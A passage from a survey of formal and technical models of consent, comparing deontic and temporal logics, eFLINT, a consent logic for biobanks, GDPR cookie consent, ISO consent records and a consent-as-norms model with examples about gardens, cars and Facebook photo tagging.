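The subscript s stands for the institution whose conventions make the connection, here the ordinary customs of property. This institutional power is separate from permission, as the case of the priest and the mixed marriage showed. If Maya's lease forbids parties, she breaks it by inviting Leo to one, but he no longer wrongs her by coming in. Her five-year-old is permitted to say "come in!", but saying it doesn't release Leo from any obligation.

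Other logicians add operators for updates. In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every performance of the action α, so the invitation becomes

[Maya says yes] ¬O_Leo(¬enter)

After Maya says yes, Leo has no obligation to stay out. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) compares three accounts of this general kind. One borrows its operator from the logic of public announcements, another uses models of events and their effects, and the third is a dynamic logic whose basic actions change norms. All three include the act that changes the norms, which the earlier formalisms lacked. According to Rong and Ding, they are weak at generalising over acts. The announcement and dynamic logics can't express "there is something Maya can do that would let Leo in", and the event account can express it only by listing every act in a particular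 model.

An agent needs this statement to work out whom to ask. If Leo's assistant starts with "Leo must stay out" and needs to find out who could lift that prohibition, it has to search over people and over acts that nobody has performed yet.

STIT logic, short for "sees to it that", was designed for such statements. The formula [Leo]φ means that Leo's present choice guarantees φ, whatever anyone else does. Rong and Ding write Leo's duty as

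O_Leo[Leo]¬enter

which reads "Leo ought to see to it that he doesn't enter". They use the same formula for Maya's claim. It doesn't mention her, and they admit that an operator with two subscripts, one for the person who owes the duty and one for the person owed, would be more faithful to Hohfeld. They left it out because it adds nothing technically unless somebody also works out how duties to different people combine into what Leo ought to do overall.

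This omission makes consent harder to model. Suppose Leo has also promised his wife that he will stay out of the garden. Maya's consent removes the duty he owes her, but not the one he owes his wife. With a single subscript, O_Leo[Leo]¬enter remains true after the invitation, so her consent appears to have had no effect.

For power, Rong and Ding use the pattern ◇[a]Xφ. The diamond means that some course of events is possible, and X means "at the next moment". Maya's power over Leo's duty is

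◇[Maya]X ¬O_Leo[Leo]¬enter

Maya can do something now that guarantees that Leo will have no duty to stay out at the next moment. She can't change his duty at the present moment because the model fixes what everyone ought to do at each moment before anyone acts in it.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the choice of one step is arbitrary. If Maya posts a letter that takes effect two moments later, she has surely used the same power, but the formula would need two Xs. Second, the diamond stands for physical possibility, which Hohfeld carefully distinguished from legal power. If Maya is under anaesthetic on Friday, she still has the say over her garden, but the formula is false because she can't do anything. The formula can also be true of the wrong person. If Leo can bulldoze the garden, he can see to it that he has no duty to stay out of it, but nobody would call that a power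 to consent.

They offer an alternative for the second problem:

□G′([a]φ → Xψ)

Here □ means "however things turn out" and G′ means "now and at all later times". In the garden example, the formula means that whenever Maya sees to it that she says yes, Leo has no duty to stay out at the next moment. The formula names the act and doesn't require Maya to be able to perform it today, so it is closer to Jones and Sergot's "counts as". But because the arrow is an ordinary "if ... then", the formula is trivially true of any act that never takes place in the model, so someone who never speaks would count as having the power to remove any duty by speaking, even everyone's duty to pay income tax.

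The temporal operators help express conditions. With an operator U for "until", an agent can record that Leo has no duty to stay out at any moment until midnight. "Until Maya withdraws" is harder to express because Rong and Ding's U requires the second event to happen eventually, so the formula would imply that Maya withdraws at some point. "Until midnight or until she withdraws, whichever comes first" avoids this problem because midnight is certain to come.

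The logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is consistent, but that time can be very long. For a closely related temporal STIT logic, Rong and Ding cite a result that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. An assistant that must decide promptly, such as one standing at a garden gate, would do better with defeasible logic.

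### "Anything, as long as the roses survive"

People often give consent in terms of outcomes. Maya might tell Leo that he can do whatever he likes in the garden as long as the roses survive. Shi shows that such a permission has more than one meaning when other people's actions also affect the outcome.

Shi's own example is a river where more than 100 grams of a pollutant a day will kill the fish. A small factory upstream may release up to 60 grams, and the city permits a new factory to release any amount as long as the fish survive. If that means any amount that *ensures* their survival, the limit is 40 grams, because the fish then live even if the other factory releases its full 60. If it means any amount that *leaves their survival possible*, the limit is 100 grams, because the fish could live if the other factory released nothing.

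In the garden example, a quiet dinner ensures that the roses survive, while a football match with twenty guests only makes it possible that they will. Leo could honestly claim to have kept to the second reading even if the roses were flattened, and Maya would feel cheated.

Shi combines this distinction with a second one, calling permission strong if every action of the relevant kind is permitted and weak if at least one is. This produces four operators.

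| Permission | What it means for the roses |
|---|---|
| Strong, to ensure | Leo may do anything that guarantees they survive |
| Strong, to admit | Leo may do anything that leaves them a chance |
| Weak, to ensure | At least one thing Leo may do guarantees they survive |
| Weak, to admit | At least one thing Leo may do leaves them a chance |

Shi proves that none of the four is definable from the others in general, though ensuring and admitting coincide when there is only one agent and the results of its actions are certain. An agent interpreting consent should presumably take the narrower reading, permission to ensure, unless the giver has accepted the risk. Checking these permissions takes little computation, since the time needed grows with the size of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. But each model comes with a fixed set of permitted actions for each agent in each state,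 so Shi's logic clarifies the scope of an existing permission without representing who gave it or how it came about.

### The garden as a program

eFLINT is a programming language for norms. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe its latest version, which keeps ability, permission and institutional power apart. Their running example is an auction. Adapted to the garden, the central declarations look roughly like this:

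```
Bool gate-open
Bool guests-allowed
Fact owner
Fact neighbour
Fact inside Identified by neighbour

Duty stay-out Holder neighbour Claimant owner
  Violated when inside(neighbour)

Act invite Actor owner Related to neighbour
  Holds when owner
  Conditioned by guests-allowed()
  Terminates stay-out(neighbour, owner)

Act withdraw Actor owner Related to neighbour
  Holds when owner
  Creates stay-out(neighbour, owner)

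Physical walk-in Actor neighbour
  Conditioned by gate-open()
  Creates inside(neighbour)
```

The duty has a holder and a claimant, as in Hohfeld. The condition on `walk-in` concerns ability, because Leo can't walk in if the gate is locked. The condition on `invite` concerns permission, because Maya isn't allowed to invite people if her lease forbids guests. The line that begins with `Terminates` gives Maya her power. If she invites Leo against the terms of her lease, eFLINT reports a violation but still ends his duty to stay out.

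Actions in eFLINT take effect even when the wrong person performs them. Suppose Zed, who owns nothing, invites Leo. The program reports a violation and terminates the duty that Leo owes to Zed, but no such duty existed, so Leo's duty to Maya remains. If the duty had no claimant, Zed's invitation would have opened Maya's garden to Leo. The language can also make a physical act count as an institutional one, as a raised hand counts as a bid in the auction, so a programmer could make Maya's wave from the porch count as an invitation. Someone would still have to interpret whether she was inviting Leo or only greeting him. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider such interpretation inherently subjective and leave it to people.

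Writing consent as a program also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a formula. If Maya withdraws consent while Leo is standing by the barbecue, the program instantly reports a violation, because it creates his duty to stay out while he is still inside. A reasonable host would give him time to leave, so the program needs another duty, such as to leave within ten minutes, before the duty to stay out returns.

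Missing records are another such gap. By default, eFLINT treats an unrecorded fact as false. A programmer can instead declare a type of fact "open", so that the program raises an error when it needs an unrecorded fact of that type. If Maya's consent is unrecorded, an agent using the default would assume that she said no, while an agent using an open type could stop and ask her.

However, the program leaves out the party. A programmer could add a purpose to the invitation, but "party" would only be a string of letters unless someone also wrote rules defining which activities belong to a party.

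Eleven software systems use eFLINT, and an industrial partner maintains one of them as a working service. The language suits programmers rather than lawyers, and its developers intend something more readable to be built on top of it.

### A logic made for consent

At least one logic is devoted to consent itself. It came out of EnCoRe, a research project on giving and revoking consent for personal data. *Formalising Requirements for a Biobank Case Study Using a Logic for Consent* (Agrafiotis, Creese and Goldsmith, 2012) applies it to the Oxford Radcliffe Biobank, both to find ambiguities in the biobank's privacy requirements and to link what users wanted to the languages systems use to state their policies.

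The logic uses Hoare triples, which computer scientists normally use to reason about programs. A triple consists of what must be true before an action, the action itself, and what is true afterwards. The rule for consenting to the use of data is

{aOδ ∧ bR†Φδ} grant(a, b, Φ, δ) {bLδ ∧ bPδ ∧ bRΦδ}

Before the grant, a owns the data δ and b is ready to accept the conditions Φ. Afterwards, b knows where the data is, may process it, and has accepted the conditions. Φ can include a time limit, a set of purposes, a list of permitted or excluded parties, and a maximum number of uses, which falls by one with each use. In the garden example, Maya owns the garden and Leo is ready to accept "for a party, until midnight". After she grants consent, he knows how to get in, may use the garden, and is bound by her terms.

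Permission can be granted at three levels. Maya can let Leo use the garden, let him also share it with people who can't share it further, or let him share it with people who may share it in turn. The middle level came from focus groups, where participants were comfortable with one further step of sharing but felt that they lost control after that. The right to share implies the right to use, so Leo loses both if Maya takes back his right to use the garden, but he can still use it himself if she takes back only his right to share it.

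Withdrawal gets much more attention here than in the other formalisms. The focus groups led to eight types of withdrawal, including deletion, a halt to processing, a halt to sharing, and anonymisation. Participants at first equated revocation with deletion, but chose more selectively once they knew the alternatives. The conditions on a withdrawal can also specify whether it may interrupt a use already in progress, which is the problem in the case of Leo at the barbecue.

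An action can create new tasks. If Maya changes her conditions, Leo must pass the change on to everyone with whom he has shared the garden. In the data version, a company that deletes someone's data may have to notify them of the deletion, but to do so it needs the email address it has just deleted.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Suppose Maya grants consent and withdraws it a minute later. If the system processes the withdrawal before the grant, it records consent that she no longer gives. To address this, the logic orders grants and withdrawals by time stamp and ranks the owner's own actions above those of the companies holding her data.

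This logic counts against the broadest version of Apeiron's claim. It represents the receiver's duties as well as a permission, and it tracks changes to consent and its withdrawal, so it models more than bare authorisation. A narrower version of her claim survives, because the logic assumes that the parties have already settled what the options are and agree on what counts as the same item of data, and it doesn't model negotiation. It can be used to check whether Leo has Maya's consent, but it doesn't explain why the garden needs her consent and the pavement doesn't, beyond including a fact that she owns the garden.

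Its treatment of purpose is limited too. A condition can restrict data use to "medical research", but a patient may welcome breast cancer research and object to diabetes research, which could reveal something about her family. The logic compares purpose labels, so it can't tell whether what the researchers do matches the label.

Some later work verifies systems against consent requirements. *Context Specification Language for Formal Verification of Consent Properties* (2023) introduces CSpeL, a language for specifying the elements involved in consent and the relations between them, and evaluates a tool on a healthcare case and a website. Such a tool can help a developer show that a system respects the consent it has recorded, but not that the consent was valid.

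None of these formalisms builds in the conditions for valid consent. Suppose Leo gets Maya's yes by telling her that he is having twelve friends over, and then sells two hundred tickets. Every formalism here would represent her yes as if he had told the truth. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a formal account of authorisation among many agents, acknowledges this limit. Its authorisation predicate records that an act took place under a rule that weights people by their stake. It doesn't establish that anyone was informed, competent, free from pressure or able to withdraw, and the paper treats these as part of what consent is rather than details of measurement. A programmer could add a precondition called `not-deceived` to any of the systems above, but it would be another uninterpreted proposition until someone supplied evidence for it.

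The table compares the formalisms on seven things that a model of consent needs. "Label" means a formalism can store the item as a name or a simple proposition but does not define it.

| Formalism | Direction | Creating act | Purpose | Conditions | Withdrawal | Validity | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | No | No | No | Poor with exceptions | No | No | Decidable |
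| Defeasible logic | No | Label | Label | Yes, with priorities and fallbacks | Only by removing the fact | No | Linear time |
| Input/output logic | No | No | Label | Yes, as inputs | Dynamic permission can block it | No | Proof systems still at an early stage |
| Hohfeld's relations | Yes | Yes, as a power | No | Only in words | Yes, unless there is an immunity | No | Not a calculus |
| Institutional power | Names who acts | Yes, by "counts as" | No | Through the institution's rules | As another power | No | eFLINT puts the idea into code |
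| Update operators | Depends on the version | Yes | No | As preconditions | As another update | No | Usually decidable |
| Temporal STIT logic | Only who owes the duty | Yes, one moment later | No | Yes, including deadlines | As another power | No | Decidable but possibly very slow |
| Shi's agentive permissions | Only who may act | No | As an outcome to ensure or admit | Through outcomes | No | No | Fast to check on a given model |
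| eFLINT | Yes | Yes | Label | Yes | Yes, if someone programs it | Label | Runs as code |
| Consent and revocation logic | Yes, through ownership | Yes | Label | Yes, including time, parties and number of uses | Yes, in several forms | No | A model checker can verify it |

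## What do digital consent records capture?

Most consent software today keeps records, such as an entry showing that a visitor pressed "accept" at 9:14 on a Tuesday, and runs none of these logics. This practice follows from the doctrine of notice and choice.

The notice-and-choice doctrine goes back to Westin, who defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. It tries to give people that control through a written notice and a button. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that the notice can't properly inform people, because one short enough to read omits important details, such as which companies will receive the data, and one that includes them is too long to read. She proposed judging a flow of information by the norms of its setting instead. For example, patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist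 but not to their employer, whatever they signed at reception.

Some evidence suggests that people read little of the terms they accept. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes building a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms each user had accepted and blocked anyone who hadn't accepted the latest one. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. This is one engineer's recollection of one company, but Dgen and BEIS are just as pessimistic in a British report on consent to data sharing. They argue that consumers think they are buying a single product and can't also absorb the data terms, so genuinely informed consent is "in practice impossible".

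### The legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires more than a click for consent to be valid. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to show that the person consented, and the person must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

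Suppose Ben's photo app asks to read the locations stored in his photos so that it can sort them by place. If the app refuses to open until he also accepts advertising, his consent to the advertising is probably not free. A single yes to "improving our services" is not specific consent. For his consent to be informed, he must know at least who is responsible for the data and what they want it for. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* sets out the Austrian rules on unambiguous consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. Under these rules, continuing to browse is not consent, a site may not tick the box in advance, and refusing must be as easy as accepting.

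Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. The app can store Ben's email address to run the account he signed up for, without his separate consent. An agent that treated every missing consent record as a prohibition would therefore misjudge much of what the app does.

### What a click on a cookie banner produces

Many consent management providers that run cookie banners in Europe follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard from the advertising industry body IAB Europe. When Ben clicks, the provider's software writes a short coded string. It contains the date, the provider's identity, the language of the banner and the version of the list of participating companies, followed by rows of ones and zeros. One row covers purposes, such as measuring advertising performance, and another covers companies. An advertising company on the page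 is supposed to check its own digit and the digits for its purposes before using his data.

If Ben had spent an hour studying the list and then accepted everything, his choices would produce the same ones and zeros as a click made in half a second. The string also has no field for whether the "reject" button was hard to find. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that the string itself can be personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address.

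The string doesn't physically stop a company from tracking him either. For *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (2022), Bollinger and colleagues used software to visit almost 30,000 websites and compare what the banners declared with the cookies the sites set. They found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of the sites, such as a cookie in the wrong category or with a misleading expiry time. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula and colleagues examined 97,000 websites popular in the EU with software that could work through a banner's settings by itself. Of the sites that let visitors reject cookies, 65.4% probably collected data after a visitor had done so. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first covers many kinds of violation and the second only one. Neither is a court finding, and both are now some years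 old. Still, a "no" in the record was weak evidence that the tracking had stopped.

### Letting the browser answer

People could instead set their preferences once and let the browser send them to every site. The European Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025, in Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. According to McDermott's *EU proposes major GDPR and Data Act reforms*, websites and apps would have to accept consent through automated, machine-readable signals, and browser makers would have to let users send those signals. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, welcomed the idea as one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers.

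The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, dropped the article from its draft of 18 June 2026 after lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The negotiating position it adopted on 21 October removes the proposal entirely, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). In late November, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before talks could proceed, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Parliament could still ask to restore the article.

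Some of the opposition is commercial. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) objects that browser makers would gain control over publishers' relationships with their readers. But newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b* reports that the Greek e-commerce association objects on legal grounds, because a general yes in the browser settings may not be the specific and informed consent that the GDPR requires.

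This objection applies to automated consent but hardly to automated refusal. Ben can refuse all tracking without knowing who wants to track him, whereas valid consent has to be for a particular company and purpose. Most existing signals are refusals. Firefox can send one called Global Privacy Control, and California will require every major browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027, according to iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals* (iubenda sells consent banners, so it has a stake in the outcome). *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 19 organisations asked the EU in September 2026 to restore Article 88b with signals that bind each company separately for each purpose. Such signals would make consent more specific, but only if browsers and companies described purposes in the same terms.

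Kosmo reports that the Council's text would still bar a site from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months after a refusal, though the Commission had wanted six. A site can follow this rule only if it records refusals as well as consents.

### One record, field by field

The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, published a richer format called a consent receipt, which the person could keep. The receipt lists the company, its privacy policy, the purposes, the categories of data, any sharing with third parties and the time of consent. It describes a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the person later withdrew consent.

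Its successor, ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), known as TS 27560, separates the receipt from a longer record that the organisation keeps. TS 27560 is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO publishes partly to gather feedback for a later standard, and a revision was under way in July 2026. The record has a header and sections for the processing, the parties and the events. The table shows what the record might contain if Ben agreed to let PhotoCo, the company behind the app, use his locations. It follows the mapping in *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024), and the terms beginning "dpv:" come from the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV).

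| Field | Ben's record | DPV term | Mandatory in TS 27560? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and person identifiers | Record 4471, user ben20 | dpv:hasIdentifier, dpv:hasDataSubject | Yes |
| Privacy notice | Link to version 3 | dpv:hasNotice | Yes |
| Purpose | Arrange photos by place | dpv:hasPurpose | Yes |
| Personal data | Location of each photo | dpv:hasPersonalData | Yes |
| Controller (who decides how to use the data) | PhotoCo | dpv:hasDataController | Yes |
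| Lawful basis | Consent | dpv:hasLegalBasis | No |
| Processing method | Automatic grouping by coordinates | dpv:hasProcessing | No |
| Storage and retention | Ireland, until Ben deletes the photo | dpv:hasStorageCondition | Yes |
| Recipients | A mapping company | dpv:hasRecipient | Yes |
| Withdrawal method | A switch in the settings | dpv:hasConsentControl | Yes |
| Event time and duration | 3 March 2026, 9:14, valid for one year | dct:date, dct:valid | Yes |
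| Event state | Given | dpv:hasConsentStatus | Yes |

If Ben withdraws his consent in June, PhotoCo adds an event with the state "withdrawn". A program can then determine that the company had his consent in April but not in July, which a single yes-or-no entry wouldn't show.

In the mapping, the GDPR requires an organisation to keep information about the processing method, including any profiling or automated decisions, but TS 27560 makes this information optional in the record. PhotoCo could therefore produce a conforming record without mentioning that its software uses Ben's locations to work out where he lives.

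Ben's receipt could contain even less. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) explains that a receipt needs only an identifier and a schema version, and that companies choose what else to include. The paper does not recommend this minimal version, and its implementation assumes that the person receives a copy of the whole record. But no law requires receipts, and few organisations issue them. Without a receipt, only the company that asked for Ben's consent has a record of what he agreed to.

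A community group at W3C, the web standards body, maintains DPV, but it isn't an official W3C standard. DPV gives purposes, kinds of data and consent states shared identifiers and arranges many of them in hierarchies. For instance, direct marketing is a kind of marketing, so a program can infer that a refusal of all marketing covers it. The biobank logic in the last section, by contrast, compared only labels. But a hierarchy helps only with distinctions someone has put into it, and "arrange photos by place" may well need a new term.

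Ben's record is a history of a consent, with no field for something PhotoCo must *not* do. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, represents the rules themselves. In simplified notation, Ben's terms might be:

```
Permission
  assigner    Ben
  assignee    PhotoCo
  target      photo locations
  action      use
  constraint  purpose = arrange photos by place
  duty        inform Ben
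Prohibition
  assigner    Ben
  assignee    PhotoCo
  target      photo locations
  action      sell
```

The duty is a condition of the permission, so PhotoCo may use the locations only after it has informed Ben. ODRL also has an action called "obtain consent", which a policy can impose as a duty, for example before the app tags Ben's friends. When a permission and a prohibition conflict, the whole policy is void unless its writer has specified which takes precedence. Voiding the policy is safer than letting the agent fall back on weak permission, but one carelessly written clause could cancel everything Ben agreed to.

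ODRL weakens the criticism that current formats reduce consent to a bare authorisation, because it includes prohibitions and duties and identifies the party on each side. The TS 27560 record describes how Ben came to agree, which ODRL does not, so a careful system would use both.

### From records to running programs

A program can ignore an accurate consent record. *A Formal Framework for Consent Management* (Tokas and Owe, 2020) addresses this by building consent into a modelling language for distributed systems. Ready-made interfaces let people see what data a system holds about them and change their settings, and the language's formal semantics checks access to personal data against their current consent while the program runs. If Ben withdrew consent at noon, code that tried to read his locations a minute later would fail the check, whereas the cookie audits could only detect such an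 access after it had happened. However, the protection covers only the system that enforces it, and it depends on programmers labelling purposes honestly, since code that built an advertising profile under the label "arrange photos by place" would pass the check.

*A Normative Multiagent Approach to Represent Data Regulation Concerns* (Alves, Correia and colleagues, 2023) turns the terms of consent into norms that agents can follow or break. Its example is open banking, in which customers let financial institutions share their data. John consents to share his financial data with BankFoo, an EU bank that plans to open a branch in Brazil. The bank has permission to use the data until John revokes his consent or 90 days pass. If he revokes it, the bank has an obligation to stop collecting data, and if it doesn't stop, it is fined 10,000 and loses three points of reputation. In Brazil consent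 lasts a year and the fine is 5,000, so the designer changes those values and runs the simulation again. John's agent can also notice if the bank is still collecting data after his consent has expired, and demand revocation.

This is closer than a cookie banner to the kind of agent Apeiron wants, because both sides can reason about the consequences of consent. But Alves and colleagues present one illustrative scenario without measurements, and set the rewards and penalties arbitrarily. They leave conflicts between the two countries' laws to future work, although a bank operating in both would face them immediately. Such rules are also easy to get wrong. The scenario's Brazilian consent expires after 365 days but comes up for renewal after 356, presumably a typing error. The EU's 90-day period comes from payment rules on how often customers must log in again, not from the GDPR, and the EU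 raised it to 180 days in 2023.

### An action nobody listed

A program can use Ben's record to check that his consent is current, that PhotoCo is the right company and that the purpose matches one on the list. Suppose the app's assistant now plans to make a short film of his summer trips, with a map, and send it to his partner. That purpose isn't on the list, so the lookup fails. But the failed lookup doesn't determine whether the assistant should ask him. Ben may have requested the film, or he may be hiding one of the trips from his partner because he was buying a ring.

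The "lawful basis" field won't settle it either, because it contains the ground PhotoCo claims, which may be the wrong one. Apeiron and colleagues find a similar gap in research on privacy assistants, software that helps people make these choices. This research often lacks a way to determine whether one consent implies another, or how consent passes from one party to the next.

Validity is slightly easier to check. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a record can't establish it alone, but the record links to the notice Ben saw. An auditor could follow the link and find a box that PhotoCo had ticked in advance, or a purpose that wasn't specific enough. The auditor couldn't find out whether Ben understood the notice, or whether his boss was standing behind him when he clicked. PhotoCo's record also doesn't show which decisions are Ben's to make or what he expected in return for agreeing,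 and the assistant would need to know both to decide about the film.

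## How can consent be written as a set of agreed norms?

Ben's consent record didn't show which decisions were his to make or what he expected in return for agreeing. The model that Apeiron and colleagues published in 2025 can represent both. They define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing a social norm, where the norm protects someone's sovereignty and the infringement has a purpose and conditions.

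Suppose Alice is moving house and wants to borrow Ben's car. A social norm protects his control over the car, so if she took it without his consent, he could call the police or demand compensation. If he lends it to her for the weekend, he gives up these responses for one purpose (the move) and under one condition (that she keeps it only for the weekend). He could use them again if she kept the car until Wednesday.

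"Infringing" is a strange word for what Alice does. In Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers*, someone borrows a car to catch a flight, and the owner's consent releases the borrower from the obligation not to take it. On that account, the borrower has no norm left to infringe. The 2025 definition seems instead to excuse a breach in advance, and an agent that took it literally might look for another car to avoid breaking a rule. In the formal part of the model, the giver's consent lifts the prohibition itself, which avoids this problem.

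### Four requirements

Apeiron and colleagues set four requirements for a model of human consent. First, an outward act is both necessary and sufficient for consent. They illustrate this with the abandoned suitcase at the airport, where other people can't tell what the owner has privately decided. If Ben could consent or withdraw in his head, nobody could check whether Alice had his permission when she took the car.

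The second is uniqueness. A consent is for a particular agent, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these creates a new consent. The paper's example, which comes from the information scholar Jens-Erik Mai, is a shopping site that recommends products based on a customer's past behaviour. The site infers that she is pregnant and starts recommending pregnancy products before she has said she wants them. Whether uniqueness rules this out depends on how narrow the stated goal is. If she agreed to "recommendations based on my browsing", the pregnancy products arguably fit.

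Third, consent must be feasible, meaning that the receiver can reach the stated goal while keeping to the agreed norms. The example is a motorcycle owner who lets a friend ride a bike that the owner knows is broken. It is adapted from Manson's *Permissive consent* (2016), in which a woman wrongly believes that her vintage Triumph doesn't work. When her boss asks to ride it, she says yes to win favour, planning to act surprised when it won't start, but it starts and the boss rides it. Manson finds it hard to see how the boss wrongs her, since she freely said yes, even though she never privately gave up her objection. The original case therefore supports the first requirement rather than the third.

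Consent also may not have to be feasible. Manson points out that people can consent to acts that never take place. If Ben lends Alice a car with a flat battery, surely he has consented, even though she can't use it. Feasibility seems more useful as a check during negotiation, because an agent that accepts impossible terms may break them.

The fourth requirement is persistence. Consent lasts until someone acts to change or revoke it. Goodin's *Consent as an act of commitment* (2024) gives the example of a parent who lets a child take the car and then falls asleep. The parent's consent still holds during sleep. Consent given ten years ago also still counts, unless the parties agreed on an expiry condition.

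### From a borrowed car to a formula

The model starts with a set of agents and the resources they own, including their bodies, goods and information. Each resource has exactly one owner. L stands for the norms in force, among them prohibitions on using other agents' resources. An action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is what becomes true when an agent performs it and r is the resource it uses or affects. Alice's action is ⟨carDriven, car⟩.

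Alice needs Ben's consent because she wants to use his car for a stated goal, moving house. They then negotiate, which here can mean anything from a long conversation to a request on a web page. If they agree, the result is a set of norms, N, with at least one authorisation and one commitment.

The authorisation has the form ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩, where G is the consent giver, R is the consent receiver and c is a condition:

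⟨Ben, Alice, c, ⟨carDriven, car⟩⟩

The condition has two parts, c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp. The first, c_det, must be true before the authorisation applies, and the second, c_exp, ends it. If Ben insists on insurance and wants the car back by Sunday night, c is

aliceInsured ∧ ¬weekendOver

Alice violates the authorisation if she drives the car uninsured or after the weekend.

The commitment runs the other way, from receiver to giver, and has the form ⟨R, G, p, g_R⟩. Here g_R is the receiver's stated goal:

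⟨Alice, Ben, carDriven, houseMoved⟩

Once Alice has driven the car, she owes it to Ben to complete the move. Alice and Ben can add other norms to N. In the paper's version of the car example, the owner forbids the borrower to park outside the old house, because the house may be in a dangerous neighbourhood.

All of this goes into a consent instance, ⟨G, R, N, g_R, t⟩, where t is the action:

⟨Ben, Alice, N, houseMoved, ⟨carDriven, car⟩⟩

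When the instance becomes active, its norms amend L. Newer norms are assumed to take priority over older ones, so Ben's authorisation overrides the standing ban on driving his car. The ban on taking his bicycle from the same garage stays in force.

However, a norm's date does not reliably indicate its authority. If newer norms always overrode older ones, a person's agreement to become someone's slave would override the older law against slavery. The model needs a way to mark norms that no consent can change, which is Singh's "consentability".

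### Why consent is an act, and why the receiver owes something

Apeiron and colleagues take their types of norm from Singh, but they treat consent as an act that puts a set of norms in place rather than as another type of norm. They do so because each of Singh's norms runs in one direction, from one subject to one object, whereas lending the car changes what Ben may demand of Alice and also gives her a duty to him. Treating consent as an act also separates it from authorisations with other origins. For instance, a city may authorise a towing company to move Ben's car from a fire lane without Ben's consent.

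It also means the parties write the norms themselves, whereas in many normative systems an outside authority issues and enforces the rules. So Ben and Alice can agree on terms that no designer foresaw, such as the rule about parking.

The model requires a commitment so that the receiver has to state what it is trying to do, which helps the two sides agree on norms that fit the situation. In her doctoral paper, Apeiron also justifies the commitment on grounds of autonomy. The authorisation fixes where the interaction starts and the commitment fixes where it ends, but the agent can decide what happens in between. If the main road is closed, Alice can take another route or make two trips without asking Ben again. This freedom is the model's most direct answer to the complaint that authorisation alone limits an agent.

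Ben wants the car back and doesn't want Alice to drive it as a taxi, but he probably doesn't mind whether she moves house, which is what the compulsory commitment requires. If she drives to her new flat, finds it flooded and goes home, she has broken her commitment to Ben, though he has lost nothing. If she moves house and also earns some money as a taxi driver that weekend, she has kept it. The uniqueness requirement is supposed to exclude driving a taxi, since that is a different goal, but neither of the two compulsory norms forbids it. Ben can add a prohibition on using the car for anything else, which the model explicitly allows. It would make more sense to require that prohibition and leave the commitment optional. In Renzo's airport case, for example, the owner waives a right and the borrower promises nothing in return.

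The authors do drop the commitment when the giver offers consent before anyone asks. They call this unsolicited consent, as opposed to solicited consent, which begins with a request from the receiver. In their example, someone hacks a Facebook user's account, and the user tells Facebook that it may delete the account because they won't use it any more:

⟨U, F, {AU}, ⊤, ⟨deletedAccount, account⟩⟩

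U is the user, F is Facebook and AU is the authorisation. The symbol ⊤ ("true") stands in for the goal, because Facebook doesn't have to state one. Facebook may delete the account but doesn't owe the user anything. The printed formula contains a slip, since its expiry condition is that the account has *not* been deleted. That is true from the start, so the permission would expire as soon as the user gave it. Presumably the permission was meant to end once the account is deleted.

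### Facebook's Tag Suggestions

The paper's main example is *Incident 122* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. According to the entry, the first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which suggested who was in a photo, allegedly stored biometric data without users' consent. This would have violated the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $550 million to settle the case, and the eventual settlement in 2021 was $650 million, according to Vanian (2022).

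Apeiron and colleagues ask how Facebook, or an agent acting for it, could have avoided this if it had no bad intentions. Their model of the case has two agents, a user and Facebook. The user owns a photo and an account, while Facebook, for simplicity, owns nothing. L forbids every agent to perform any action on a resource that belongs to someone else, which gives three prohibitions for Facebook:

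- Facebook may not scan the photo.
- Facebook may not store biometric data from the photo.
- Facebook may not delete the account.

The user then agrees to let Facebook scan the photo in order to suggest a tag. N contains an authorisation (AU) and a commitment (CO):

AU = ⟨U, F, uploadedPhoto ∧ ¬deletedAccount, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩

CO = ⟨F, U, scannedPhoto, suggestTag⟩

Facebook may scan the photo once the user has uploaded it, until the user deletes the account. If it scans the photo, it owes the user a tag suggestion. The consent instance is

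⟨U, F, {AU, CO}, suggestTag, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩

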